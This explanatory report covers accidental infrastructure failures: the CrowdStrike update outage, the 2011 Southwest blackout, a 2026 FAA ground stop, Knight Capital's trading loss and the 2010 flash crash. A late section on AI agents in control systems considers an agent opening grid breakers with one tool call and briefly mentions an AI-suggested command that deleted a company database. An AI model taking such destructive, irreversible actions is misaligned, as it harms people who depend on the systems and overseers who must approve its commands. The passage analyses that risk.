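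CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by the evening of July 24 and about 99%, close to the normal level, by July 29. Reaching 99% took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as the update had been live. Some companies needed weeks to recover, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, and Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

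Spare computers that also ran Windows and Falcon received the same file. Macs and Linux computers did not use the file and kept working.

### The reach and cost of the outage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were far out of proportion to that share because many companies that run critical services use Falcon. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines. Airlines around the world cancelled about 5,000 flights that day. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights before it recovered, and put its losses at about $500 million.

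The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix, which monitors online services and sells insurance against their failure. Its report *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates a direct loss of $5.4 billion to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, which was closely involved in the event. Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted 124 of the other 499 companies. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the average loss at $44 million, ranging from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline.

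Parametrix estimated these figures with a model rather than from the companies' accounts, and published them only five days after the outage. It also has a commercial interest in showing that outages are expensive. But the estimate excludes smaller companies, foreign companies and the losses of firms that depended on the 124 companies. Delta's own figure is about three and a half times the model's average for an airline. The worldwide total was therefore probably higher than $5.4 billion.

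Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the large companies' loss, or at most $1.08 billion. CyberCube, a cyber-risk modelling firm, made an early estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, according to CIO Dive.

The crash did not erase disks, so apart from unsaved work, most of what people lost for good was time and money.

### Harm to patients

The most detailed research on hospitals comes from a team at the University of California, San Diego, that was already monitoring hospital networks for signs of ransomware. The team checked every few hours whether hospitals' internet-facing systems responded. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals the team had data for, or 34%.

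The researchers then looked at what 1,098 of the disrupted services did. They classed 239 as directly involved in patient care, including access to health records, medical scans and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% of those with a measured recovery time were down for more than 48 hours.

The link to CrowdStrike is strongest for connections to electronic health records. These had an average of 6 outages a day in the two weeks before July 19, 128 that day and about 10 a day afterwards. The total of 759 hospitals is less certain. Most of them counted as disrupted because unusually few of their machines responded, which can happen by chance on any day. Microsoft's cloud also had a separate failure on July 18.

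The study has no data on injuries or deaths. Tully and colleagues could not rule out that some hospitals had a way to keep working when a system stopped responding, and they note a general lack of research on how such failures affect patients. There is good evidence that losing these systems makes errors more likely, but there is no reliable count of the patients this outage harmed.

### Comparison with the thresholds

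The outage clearly passed the laws' $1 billion damage threshold for catastrophe. The modelled loss to large US companies alone is more than $5 billion, not counting the $25 billion fall in CrowdStrike's market value. It is unknown whether the outage also passed the threshold for deaths and serious injuries. Like the other accidental outages, it would fall outside the laws' own definitions, so the thresholds are used here only as a measure of size.

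The damage from the faulty update was far below the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, which is about 1,850 times Parametrix's estimate. Even if the worldwide cost was ten times that estimate, it was less than 1% of the threshold.

The outage is strong evidence that one organisation's routine action can damage others. CrowdStrike's own systems kept working while its customers' computers crashed.

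### Staged release

Staged release means sending a change to a few machines first and continuing only if they still work. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of the sensor. It installed them on its own computers, then gave them to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company skipped these steps for detection rules, which it classed as configuration data rather than code and wanted to deliver quickly.

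If CrowdStrike had sent the July 19 file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million computers and waited before sending it to the rest, at most 85,000 would have crashed. A company with 40,000 of the computers would have had about 400 crash, and its own staff could probably have repaired them in a day or two.

How well a staged release works depends on the length of the wait between stages. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty update. The table shows what would have happened with the same reaction time if the second stage had gone to 10% of the computers and the third to all of them.

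| Wait between stages | Stage reached after 78 minutes | Computers crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |
| 1 hour | 10% | 850,000 |
| 30 minutes | 100% | up to 8.5 million |

An automatic check could stop the release much sooner, since crashed computers stop reporting to CrowdStrike. It would also be more reliable than waiting for complaints, which might come in slowly if each customer lost only a few machines.

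If the update is held back from the other 99% of computers, attackers may strike them before the new rules arrive. That risk can be serious when an attack is already spreading. It was a weak reason to hurry on July 19, because CrowdStrike describes the update as a way to gather information on possible new attack techniques.

Staged release also fails to catch faults that appear late or only under rare conditions. Microsoft released its gateway fix gradually in 2026, but the defect still went unnoticed for more than three months. The fault in CrowdStrike's update was much easier to catch because it crashed computers almost immediately.

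### What CrowdStrike changed

Within about a week, CrowdStrike had added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and another that compares the number of fields with the number of values when the company builds the sensor. It corrected the validator and began testing every new rule. It also began releasing rules in stages. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told Congress that the company now sends them to gradually larger groups and can reverse a release if it finds a problem, according to SecurityWeek.

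Customers can now also choose when and where new rules arrive, and VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* reports that they can pin a particular version. To speed up repairs, the sensor can now detect that a computer keeps crashing and switch it to safe mode automatically, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*. This could save a great deal of manual work if it operates early enough in the start-up process.

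The changes appear to have held so far. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) names Microsoft, AWS, Google, Verizon and the internet company Cloudflare, but not CrowdStrike. That is weak evidence, partly because the list covers cloud services, but mainly because the earlier record was also good. Before the faulty update, CrowdStrike had sent out rules in the same way since Falcon began without a failure on this scale, so a little over two years without one cannot show that the new system is safe. Staged release is a better reason for confidence, because it would limit the damage from a similar fault even if every other check missed it.

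Cloudflare made a similar mistake in November 2025, when it changed a configuration file used by its security system. The file grew larger than expected, spread across the company's network and caused crashes, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

Pressure to update quickly has also grown. AI tools now find software flaws much faster, and Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in one monthly update in the autumn of 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Releasing each fix in slow stages gives a company more time to notice a bad one, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer.

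### A thought experiment: an update that erased disks

The fault in the July 19 update crashed Windows but could not have erased each computer's disk. The sensor read from the wrong part of memory but wrote nothing there, and the file held only detection rules. A faulty version of the sensor itself would be a more plausible cause of erased disks, but CrowdStrike already released new versions in stages.

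The erasure would have spread just as fast, but to repair the damage, staff would have had to reinstall Windows on every computer and restore its data from a backup, rather than just delete one file. Backups on Linux machines, with a cloud provider or on disconnected disks would probably have survived. Backups on Windows servers running Falcon could have been erased along with the originals, as PocketOS's ordinary backups first appeared to have been.

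Ransomware attacks give a rough idea of how long recovery might take. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals that have to switch to emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average. If the large companies in Parametrix's estimate were disrupted for about two days on average, and costs grew in proportion to time, 24 days would cost them about $65 billion. Both assumptions are guesses. Costs might grow more slowly as people found other ways to work, or faster because every company would need the same technicians at once and some would go bankrupt.

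More than 50 deaths or serious injuries would also be quite likely, because that is about one for every 15 of the 759 hospitals in the American study, over several weeks without normal records or scans. Ten million deaths would be more than 13,000 per hospital. Even if the harm were spread across ten times as many hospitals, including those in other countries, there would be more than 1,300 deaths at each.

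A global catastrophe would therefore take much more than the loss of these computers. More than 99% of Windows machines would still work, as would computers running other systems. Parametrix found that software and IT companies were among the least affected in the real outage, largely because most of their cloud servers run Linux. Many of the services needed for rebuilding would probably remain available.

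## Errors in a power grid and an air traffic network

During the CrowdStrike outage the electricity stayed on, so staff could walk to each crashed computer and repair it. In other cases, the infrastructure itself fails. On September 8, 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped a step in a routine procedure, and about 2.7 million customers in the US Southwest and Mexico lost power. On November 13, 2026, a technician installed a router in Arkansas, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures in the United States. People made both mistakes, and ordinary automation spread them. No AI agent is known to have been involved in either.

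### The blackout of September 2011

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the blackout together. They reconstructed more than 100 events that took place in less than 11 minutes (FERC and NERC, 2012).

The trouble began on a 500,000-volt line that carried power from Arizona towards San Diego. A bank of capacitors on the line had switched off automatically, and the utility, Arizona Public Service, sent a technician to isolate it. The technician had done similar work about a dozen times. An operator read out steps 6 to 16 of a written order, and the technician repeated each one back.

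After step 6, while trying to arrange help with a later step, the technician wrote the completion time on the line for step 8. A few minutes later the technician looked at the sheet and continued from step 9, skipping step 8, which would have given the current a route around the capacitors. As a result, the switch the technician began to crank open was still carrying current, which jumped the gap as an arc. The technician stayed underneath and kept cranking, hoping to break the arc before it did more damage, but the arc grew until it connected two of the line's three conductors. Automatic protection disconnected the line 43 milliseconds later.

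The premise about redundancy relies on checks by a second person, such as the operator's check here. The operator confirmed that the technician had understood the steps, but not that the technician then carried them out in order.

The power immediately took other routes. Electricity divides among the available paths according to how easily each one conducts, and no operator chooses the split. Most of the power moved to five lines that run south from the Los Angeles area to San Diego, past the San Onofre nuclear plant. About 23% went through weaker local networks. The load on two transformers in the Coachella Valley, owned by a local utility called the Imperial Irrigation District, rose from 83% of their normal rating to 130%. Relays disconnect transformers before too much current damages them, and the relays on these two were set to do so at 127%.

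At San Onofre, another automatic scheme would cut all five northern lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. Each failure brought the current closer to that limit.

| Time (p.m., Pacific) | What happened | Current on the northern lines afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27:39 | The Arizona line disconnected | 5,900 amps |
| 3:28:16 | Both Coachella Valley transformers disconnected | 6,600 amps |
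| 3:32:10 | A third transformer, Ramon, disconnected, and local customers began losing power | about 7,200 amps |
| 3:35:40 to 3:37:41 | Transformers and a power plant around Yuma disconnected | 7,800 amps |
| 3:37:55 | A line in the Imperial Irrigation District disconnected | 8,400 amps |
| 3:37:58 | A protection scheme shut down generators in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
| 3:38:02 | The same scheme disconnected a line between San Diego's network and the district's | 8,700 amps |
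| 3:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cut all five lines | none |

San Diego, Yuma and Baja California now had far less generation than they needed. Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance, but generators were shutting down at the same time. Mexico's utility cut off 512 megawatts of demand and lost about 590 megawatts of supply. The whole area lost power within 17 seconds.

Some of the automation made things worse. The scheme that shut down the Mexican generators was meant to protect a transformer, but the shutdown forced San Diego to draw more power through the northern lines. In FERC and NERC's simulation, if the scheme had disconnected only its own line, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its power.

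### Why operators could not reverse it

Arizona Public Service told the regional coordinator that it expected to have its line back within minutes, so the coordinator waited. But the alternating current at the two ends of the line had drifted out of step by more than the 60 degrees that the line's equipment allowed, and reconnecting a line in that condition can damage generators. Narrowing the gap would have required raising generation on one side and lowering it on the other, and there wasn't enough spare generation to do that. The line came back about an hour and a half later.

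California's grid operator saw that too much power was flowing through the northern lines, but it believed it had 30 minutes to respond. It called on small power plants that take 10 or 20 minutes to start, and nobody was watching the 8,000-amp limit.

Cutting off some customers in San Diego on purpose was a faster option. The city's utility estimated that it could have shed about 240 megawatts in two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. By simple proportion, that would have lowered the current by about 620 amps, from the last reading of 8,700 to roughly 8,080. The utility would have needed to cut slightly more power than that, and to start several minutes before anyone understood the danger.

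### The N-1 rule

Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N components to keep working after it loses any one of them, whether a generator, a transformer or a line. After a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid to survive another.

Suppose three identical lines feed a city, and each can carry 100 units of power. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its power. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other two would need to carry 120 each, so they would disconnect. In both cases the city gets all the power it needs until a line fails, so nobody outside the grid notices when it can no longer withstand losing a line.

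This is why the inquiry put most of the blame on planning and awareness. The technician's mistake caused the Arizona line to fail that afternoon, but lightning could have done the same, and under the N-1 rule the grid should have survived its loss. The line had gone out of service several times before, most recently on July 7, without starting a cascade.

In September, summer was officially over and power plants had begun to close for maintenance, but the temperature in the Imperial Irrigation District still reached 115 degrees Fahrenheit. The district's plan for September 8 relied on an older study that assumed summer levels of generation, over 1,000 megawatts more than the area had. A Mexican plant accounted for more than 600 of the missing megawatts, and its closure was posted on a public website. Arizona Public Service did no day-ahead studies and used seasonal and annual ones instead.

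Forty-four minutes before the line failed, the district's own software had also warned that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other enough to disconnect it. The operator didn't have that display open, and the alarm made no sound.

Neighbouring utilities paid little attention to those transformers because one side of them ran at 92,000 volts, below the usual 100,000-volt threshold for the main grid. In 2011 even professional grid operators did not know which parts of their system were dangerous, and redundancy and caution work only if people know that.

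An AI agent with permission to open the Arizona line could have started the same cascade with one tool call. On a day when the grid met the N-1 rule, that call would have done little. The premise that no single command is enough therefore held for this grid on July 7 but not on September 8, and its operators could not tell which condition the grid was in.

### What would turn hours into weeks

San Diego had all its power back in 12 hours and Baja California in 10. The two nuclear units at San Onofre took more than three days to return to service, but other plants supplied power in their place.

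Recovery was quick partly because the relays disconnected equipment before it burned out. This helped the blackout spread but left most of the grid ready to use again. Large transformers are usually built to order, and replacing one can take a year or more. If several had failed, engineers could have restored only partial power to some areas, perhaps with rolling cuts, until new ones arrived.

Wrong relay settings could cause that kind of damage. The Imperial Irrigation District meant the Ramon transformer to disconnect at 120% of its normal rating, but it was set to 207%, and apparently nobody noticed. The error happened to help this time, because it kept the transformer in service for about four extra minutes. A command that raised the limit on many transformers would have no visible effect until the next overload, when the equipment might burn.

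A blackout can also last because the restart fails. Most power plants need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can produce any. If a whole region loses power, engineers have to begin with the few plants that can start on their own, then connect others one at a time while keeping supply and demand balanced. This is called a black start. Nobody had to attempt one in 2011, because every utility could get power from its own plants or from a neighbour that still had power. Even so, operators at San Onofre and the neighbouring utility argued for half an hour about the conditions for resetting the scheme that had disconnected the lines.

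FERC and NERC list harms including closed schools, stalled traffic, sewage spills and millions of people without air conditioning in the heat. They mention no deaths in that summary, though a death from heat or a stopped breathing machine is easy to mistake for an ordinary one. Utility statistics count each meter as one customer, and analysts usually multiply by two or three to estimate people, so between 5.4 million and 8.1 million people probably lost power. At the US death rate of about 9 per 1,000 a year, roughly 150 people in a population of six million die on an ordinary day. If a blackout raised deaths by a tenth, the extra deaths would pass 50, the number in the legal threshold for catastrophe, within four days.

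A rise of that size seems likely in a long blackout, as water pumps stop, medicines spoil and hospital generators run out of fuel. The toll over several weeks is much harder to estimate, because people would leave and help would arrive from places that still had power. But the threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, which is more than the number of people who lost power in 2011. The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada cut power to about 50 million people. "What decides whether damage spreads" covers how often blackouts grow that large.

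### The flight stoppage of November 2026

The FAA directs American air traffic using a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fibre, which required new equipment to link the old parts of the network to the new ones.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account on December 1. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Bedford said that an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. The technician returned on November 13, but an undetected fault in the main fibre line interfered with the set-up. Bedford testified that the technician "ultimately forced it through" and that a flood of signals then spread from a backup copper line across the network, according to KSL's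 *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that older equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres that handle high-altitude traffic had intermittent trouble with radar and radio. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the fault affected both their primary and backup lines. As with CrowdStrike's customers, the backup failed along with the primary, in this case because the same connection attempts reached both.

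It took hours to find the source. In a review, Cisco, which made the older routers, blamed L3Harris's slow detection for prolonging the disruption, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

#### Conflicting accounts

The date was Friday, November 13. Some reports give November 12, the day the Microsoft outage described in "Errors inside a cloud provider's control systems" began.

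IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* puts the first instability at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, the ground stop order at about 3:54 and the reopening at 8:15. By those times, the stop lasted about four hours and 21 minutes, and the reopening came four hours and 39 minutes after the first instability.

Accounts of the cause differ partly because the cause affects who pays. Early reports spoke of a faulty router, while CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) describes a routine replacement. The second account is closer, since the trouble started when the technician connected new equipment. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the device was sound and that L3Harris had configured it badly. According to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*,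 the device's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, agrees that it worked as configured and adds that it wasn't strictly a router. These explanations overlap a good deal. Duffy has asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

**The number of cancelled flights** rose with later counts. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported 5,000 as of 8 p.m. on Friday. The next day CBS News' *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop* reported about 9,159, and the FAA later recorded roughly 12,462, though it did not attribute all of them to the stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives more than 18,000 over three days, which is the best figure for the whole event but includes flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway. The Los Angeles Times'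 *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the earlier average cancellation rate at 3.4% of US departures, or about 1,400 flights on a day as busy as that Saturday. The widely repeated figure of 1.5 million passengers was originally an estimate of how many people had planned to fly after 4 p.m. on Friday, not a count of people stranded.

#### A site that nobody thought important

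A senator asked why L3Harris was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon. Duffy answered that the department had considered El Dorado a remote site with "limited to no impact" on national airspace. The Coachella Valley transformers had seemed just as unimportant.

Experience had supported that view. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris had completed 68 earlier installations without incident. By the rule of three, 68 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 4%, which is far too high for work that can close a country's airspace. The FAA has since suspended further installations and turned off the feature involved on more than 60 similar devices.

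### Safe states

Engineers call a condition a safe state if a system can stay in it without doing harm while people look for the fault. An aircraft parked at a gate is in a safe state, so when the radar and radio signals became unreliable, the FAA could make the country's air traffic safer by stopping further takeoffs. Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of US flights canceled, delayed as air travel system recovers* (2026) quotes Duffy as saying, "We shut the system down". Most of the cancelled flights resulted from that order, which was deliberate and reversible.

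Stopping flights still left planes and crews in the wrong cities, and airlines needed the whole weekend to restore their schedules. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air when the order came, and they remained at risk while controllers guided them down over the failing network. The controllers managed it because some frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Losing all of them would have been far more dangerous, although pilots train for lost communications. A single collision between two airliners could have passed the legal threshold of 50 deaths.

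The same choice protected passengers in January 2023, after a mistake much more like the one at PocketOS. Texas Public Radio reports that the FAA halted departures across the country after contract workers accidentally deleted files in the system that sends pilots safety notices. The deletion stopped a national service, but the lasting loss was mostly time.

A power grid as a whole has no equivalent safe state. Each piece of equipment can be made safe by disconnecting it, but in 2011 relays disconnected one transformer after another, and each time the load moved to whatever was still connected. The grid must keep supply and demand equal from second to second, and switching everything off would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. The nearest thing to a safe state is to cut off some customers early enough to keep power on for the rest, and someone has to decide to do that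 before the power fails.

### AI agents in control systems

An AI system can advise the people who run such equipment, by forecasting demand or proposing an action for a person to accept or reject. It can also send commands directly to a breaker, a valve or a router. The same model can do either, depending on what credentials it has and whether a person must approve its actions.

There is little public evidence of AI agents issuing such commands. CybersecAsia reports that utilities and ports in the Asia-Pacific region are rapidly adopting AI automation, for example to balance demand on power grids, but it names no operator that lets a language model control equipment without a person's approval. The FAA has begun to introduce an AI-enhanced tool called SMART. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, quickly denied any connection to the stoppage, and later testimony about the router supports the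 denial.

Forecasts that AI will cause infrastructure failures also have little support so far. In February 2026 a technology consultancy predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. CybersecAsia notes that the prediction came from a press release that did not include a full method, and that such failures have rarely begun with AI alone.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises operators who add automation to industrial control systems to keep manual overrides and safety controls, according to CybersecAsia. But an override helps only if a person has time to use it. In 2011, the first two transformers disconnected within 40 seconds, and the operators spent much of the next ten minutes waiting for a line that could not be reconnected.

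Time pressure also makes an AI's advice work more like a command. Alexey Grigorev approved the command that deleted DataTalks.Club's database because it seemed logical, even though nobody was in a hurry. A grid operator with four minutes left and one plausible suggestion on the screen would probably approve it too. Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, warns that decisions could become unsafe if AI recommendations come to override established manual checks.

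But keeping AI out of the control room also has risks. The warning that could have prevented the 2011 blackout was on a display that nobody had open. Even an agent that couldn't switch any equipment could have read the warning and alerted the operator, who would have had 44 minutes to start more generators.

The N-1 rule protects a grid against the loss of one component, but an agent that can issue commands might open several breakers with a single tool call. Utilities could adapt Amazon's limit on removing servers by having their control software block any command that would leave the grid unable to survive the loss of another component. To identify such commands, the software would need an accurate model of the surrounding networks, which the Imperial Irrigation District did not have in 2011.

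## Trading software that repeated an error

Operators in the 2011 blackout had about ten minutes to act before the power failed, while the damage at Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, built up over about 45 minutes. On August 1, 2012, the firm's software sent mistaken orders to the stock market throughout that time, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A technician had made a mistake while installing new code, and ordinary automation, not an AI agent, repeated the resulting error millions of times.

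### The server that kept the old code

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, investigated the loss. Its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, settled the case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The error occurred in Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 each. It has to count the shares bought so that it stops at 1,000.

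Knight had stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the code that counted executed shares to another place in the program. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested it.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code from all eight router servers, so that the flag would have only its new meaning. Staff began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

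Installing the code in stages did not help, although a staged release would have greatly limited the CrowdStrike outage. The exchange's program had not started when the code was being installed, so the earlier stages could show little about how the servers would handle the flagged orders.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled these orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

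Knight was entitled to trade, so the exchanges had no reason to reject an order merely because it came from Knight.

### Rate multiplied by time

When automation repeats an error and the harm continues at a steady rate,

total damage = rate of harm × time until someone stops it

Knight Capital (2012) reported in its quarterly results a loss of $461.1 million from the error, including later related costs. Averaged over 45 minutes, that is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The table uses this average to estimate the loss at other stopping times.

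| Time until the trading stops | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (the actual case) | $461 million |
| 98 minutes | $1 billion |

The average trade involved about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115, so anyone who looked at a single trade might have seen nothing alarming.

The real rate of loss varied. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the previous week's average. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third, and the surge peaked at 9:58. The first five minutes therefore probably cost less than the $51 million in the table, and stopping the software early would have saved more of the total than the average rate suggests.

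### Why it took so long to stop

The first warnings were 97 automatic emails that one of Knight's systems sent to staff before the market opened, starting at 8:01 a.m. The emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The exchange called Knight at about 9:35, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot, and had to call several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. Knight's managers could see a large position building up, but not where it came from. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and did not show each account's limits.

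The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the trading within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router, which also had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones.

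Staff then made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders were still arriving with the flag, and without the new code those servers also ran Power Peg. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a sudden fault, but it is safe only if the old version can handle what the system is now receiving.

If the router divided flagged orders equally among its servers, the failed repair could have multiplied the rate of harm by up to eight. The growth in trading before 9:58 is consistent with this, but other firms' reactions also added to the volume, so the growth does not show how much of the loss the repair caused.

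Knight had already had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The loss was big enough for everyone involved to notice, but Knight corrected only that system and did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. This is evidence against the premise that small failures make people cautious before a large one.

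The case also counts against the premise about checks. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond a firm's financial limits. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but in that review they never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

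### Why most of the loss stayed with Knight

Much of the $461 million Knight lost went to the firms and investors that traded with it. Knight's purchases pushed prices up, and it lost money when it sold the shares back at lower prices. The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) describes other companies' programs recognising the mistaken orders and trading against them. The economy as a whole therefore lost much less than Knight did. An outage that leaves thousands of people unable to work is different, because nobody else receives the hours they lose.

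Knight said the orders did not harm its clients. The SEC found that they affected other people in the market, some of whom got worse prices and some better. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. But the disturbance did not cause a general fall in prices. HPPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) reports that the Dow Jones index of large companies was up slightly by early afternoon.

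Exchanges also had some limits in place. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that automatic halts had stopped trading in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply, and she credited clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). Under those rules, the New York Stock Exchange reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, as The Trade reports. Knight asked the SEC to let it undo more trades, but the SEC refused, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). Cancelling more trades would have moved part of the loss to people who had bought or sold in good faith.

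Goldman Sachs fared better a year later, when a software error sent mistaken options orders that led to trades in about 1.5 million contracts within minutes. Exchanges cancelled roughly 80% of the mistaken contracts on two of the platforms, and Goldman lost tens of millions of dollars, according to Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). Whether a firm can recover from bad trades therefore depends partly on the exchange's rules and how far the prices were from normal.

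The loss was larger than Knight's revenue for the previous quarter. Goldman agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount, but some customers had begun sending their orders elsewhere. On August 6 a group of financial firms, including the trading firm Getco, provided $400 million in exchange for stock that they could convert into about 267 million shares, or roughly $1.50 a share. Knight's shares had closed at $2.58 four days earlier, after falling heavily. Knight Capital (2012) said that without this money the crisis would have threatened its ability to continue operating. Knight merged with Getco the following year.

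This rescue matters because many firms depended on Knight. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that the firm handled 11% of American stock trading in early 2012, and that smaller brokers might have had trouble replacing it quickly. If Knight had gone bankrupt before paying for its trades, some of the loss could also have passed to the institutions that guarantee payment. The last row of the table is therefore a little misleading, since Knight probably could not have paid the whole billion dollars it would have lost after 98 minutes.

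### The fall of May 6, 2010

Two years earlier, an automated sale had helped start a fall across the whole American stock market, though the software had not malfunctioned. A mutual fund company wanted protection against falling share prices, so it told a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

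*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the CFTC and SEC, the regulators of futures and stocks, describes how the program worked. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If worried traders then began reselling contracts to each other and volume rose to 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400, even if no new buyers had arrived.

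The program started at 2:32 p.m. and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading records of every account in this market for their paper *The Flash Crash*. They found that the traders who normally buy from sellers and quickly resell never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the sale. By 2:45, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

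The fall spread because traders bought cheap E-mini contracts and sold the corresponding shares. Falling share prices also triggered customers' standing orders to sell. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, and shares in Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, briefly fell about 37%. Most prices had recovered by 3:08. The Dow ended the day down 3.2%, according to the SEC.

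The sale was only part of the cause. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, so the program accounted for less than half of those sales. The program did great damage while buyers were scarce. It kept selling under the same instruction until 2:51, while prices were rising again, but did little damage once buyers had returned.

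### Trading halts

At 2:45:28 p.m., the E-mini's exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt. The exchange then used an auction to find a new starting price. Prices steadied almost at once, which suggests that even a very short pause can help when programs are reacting to each other's trades.

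The halt applied only to the E-mini, and many individual stocks kept falling. At the time, an exchange could pause trading in a single stock, but other exchanges did not have to follow. After the fall, the SEC approved rules that apply a pause in one stock to every American market, as its *Investor Bulletin* explains. Separate market-wide halts, introduced after the crashes of the 1980s, stop trading in all stocks if the whole market falls far enough.

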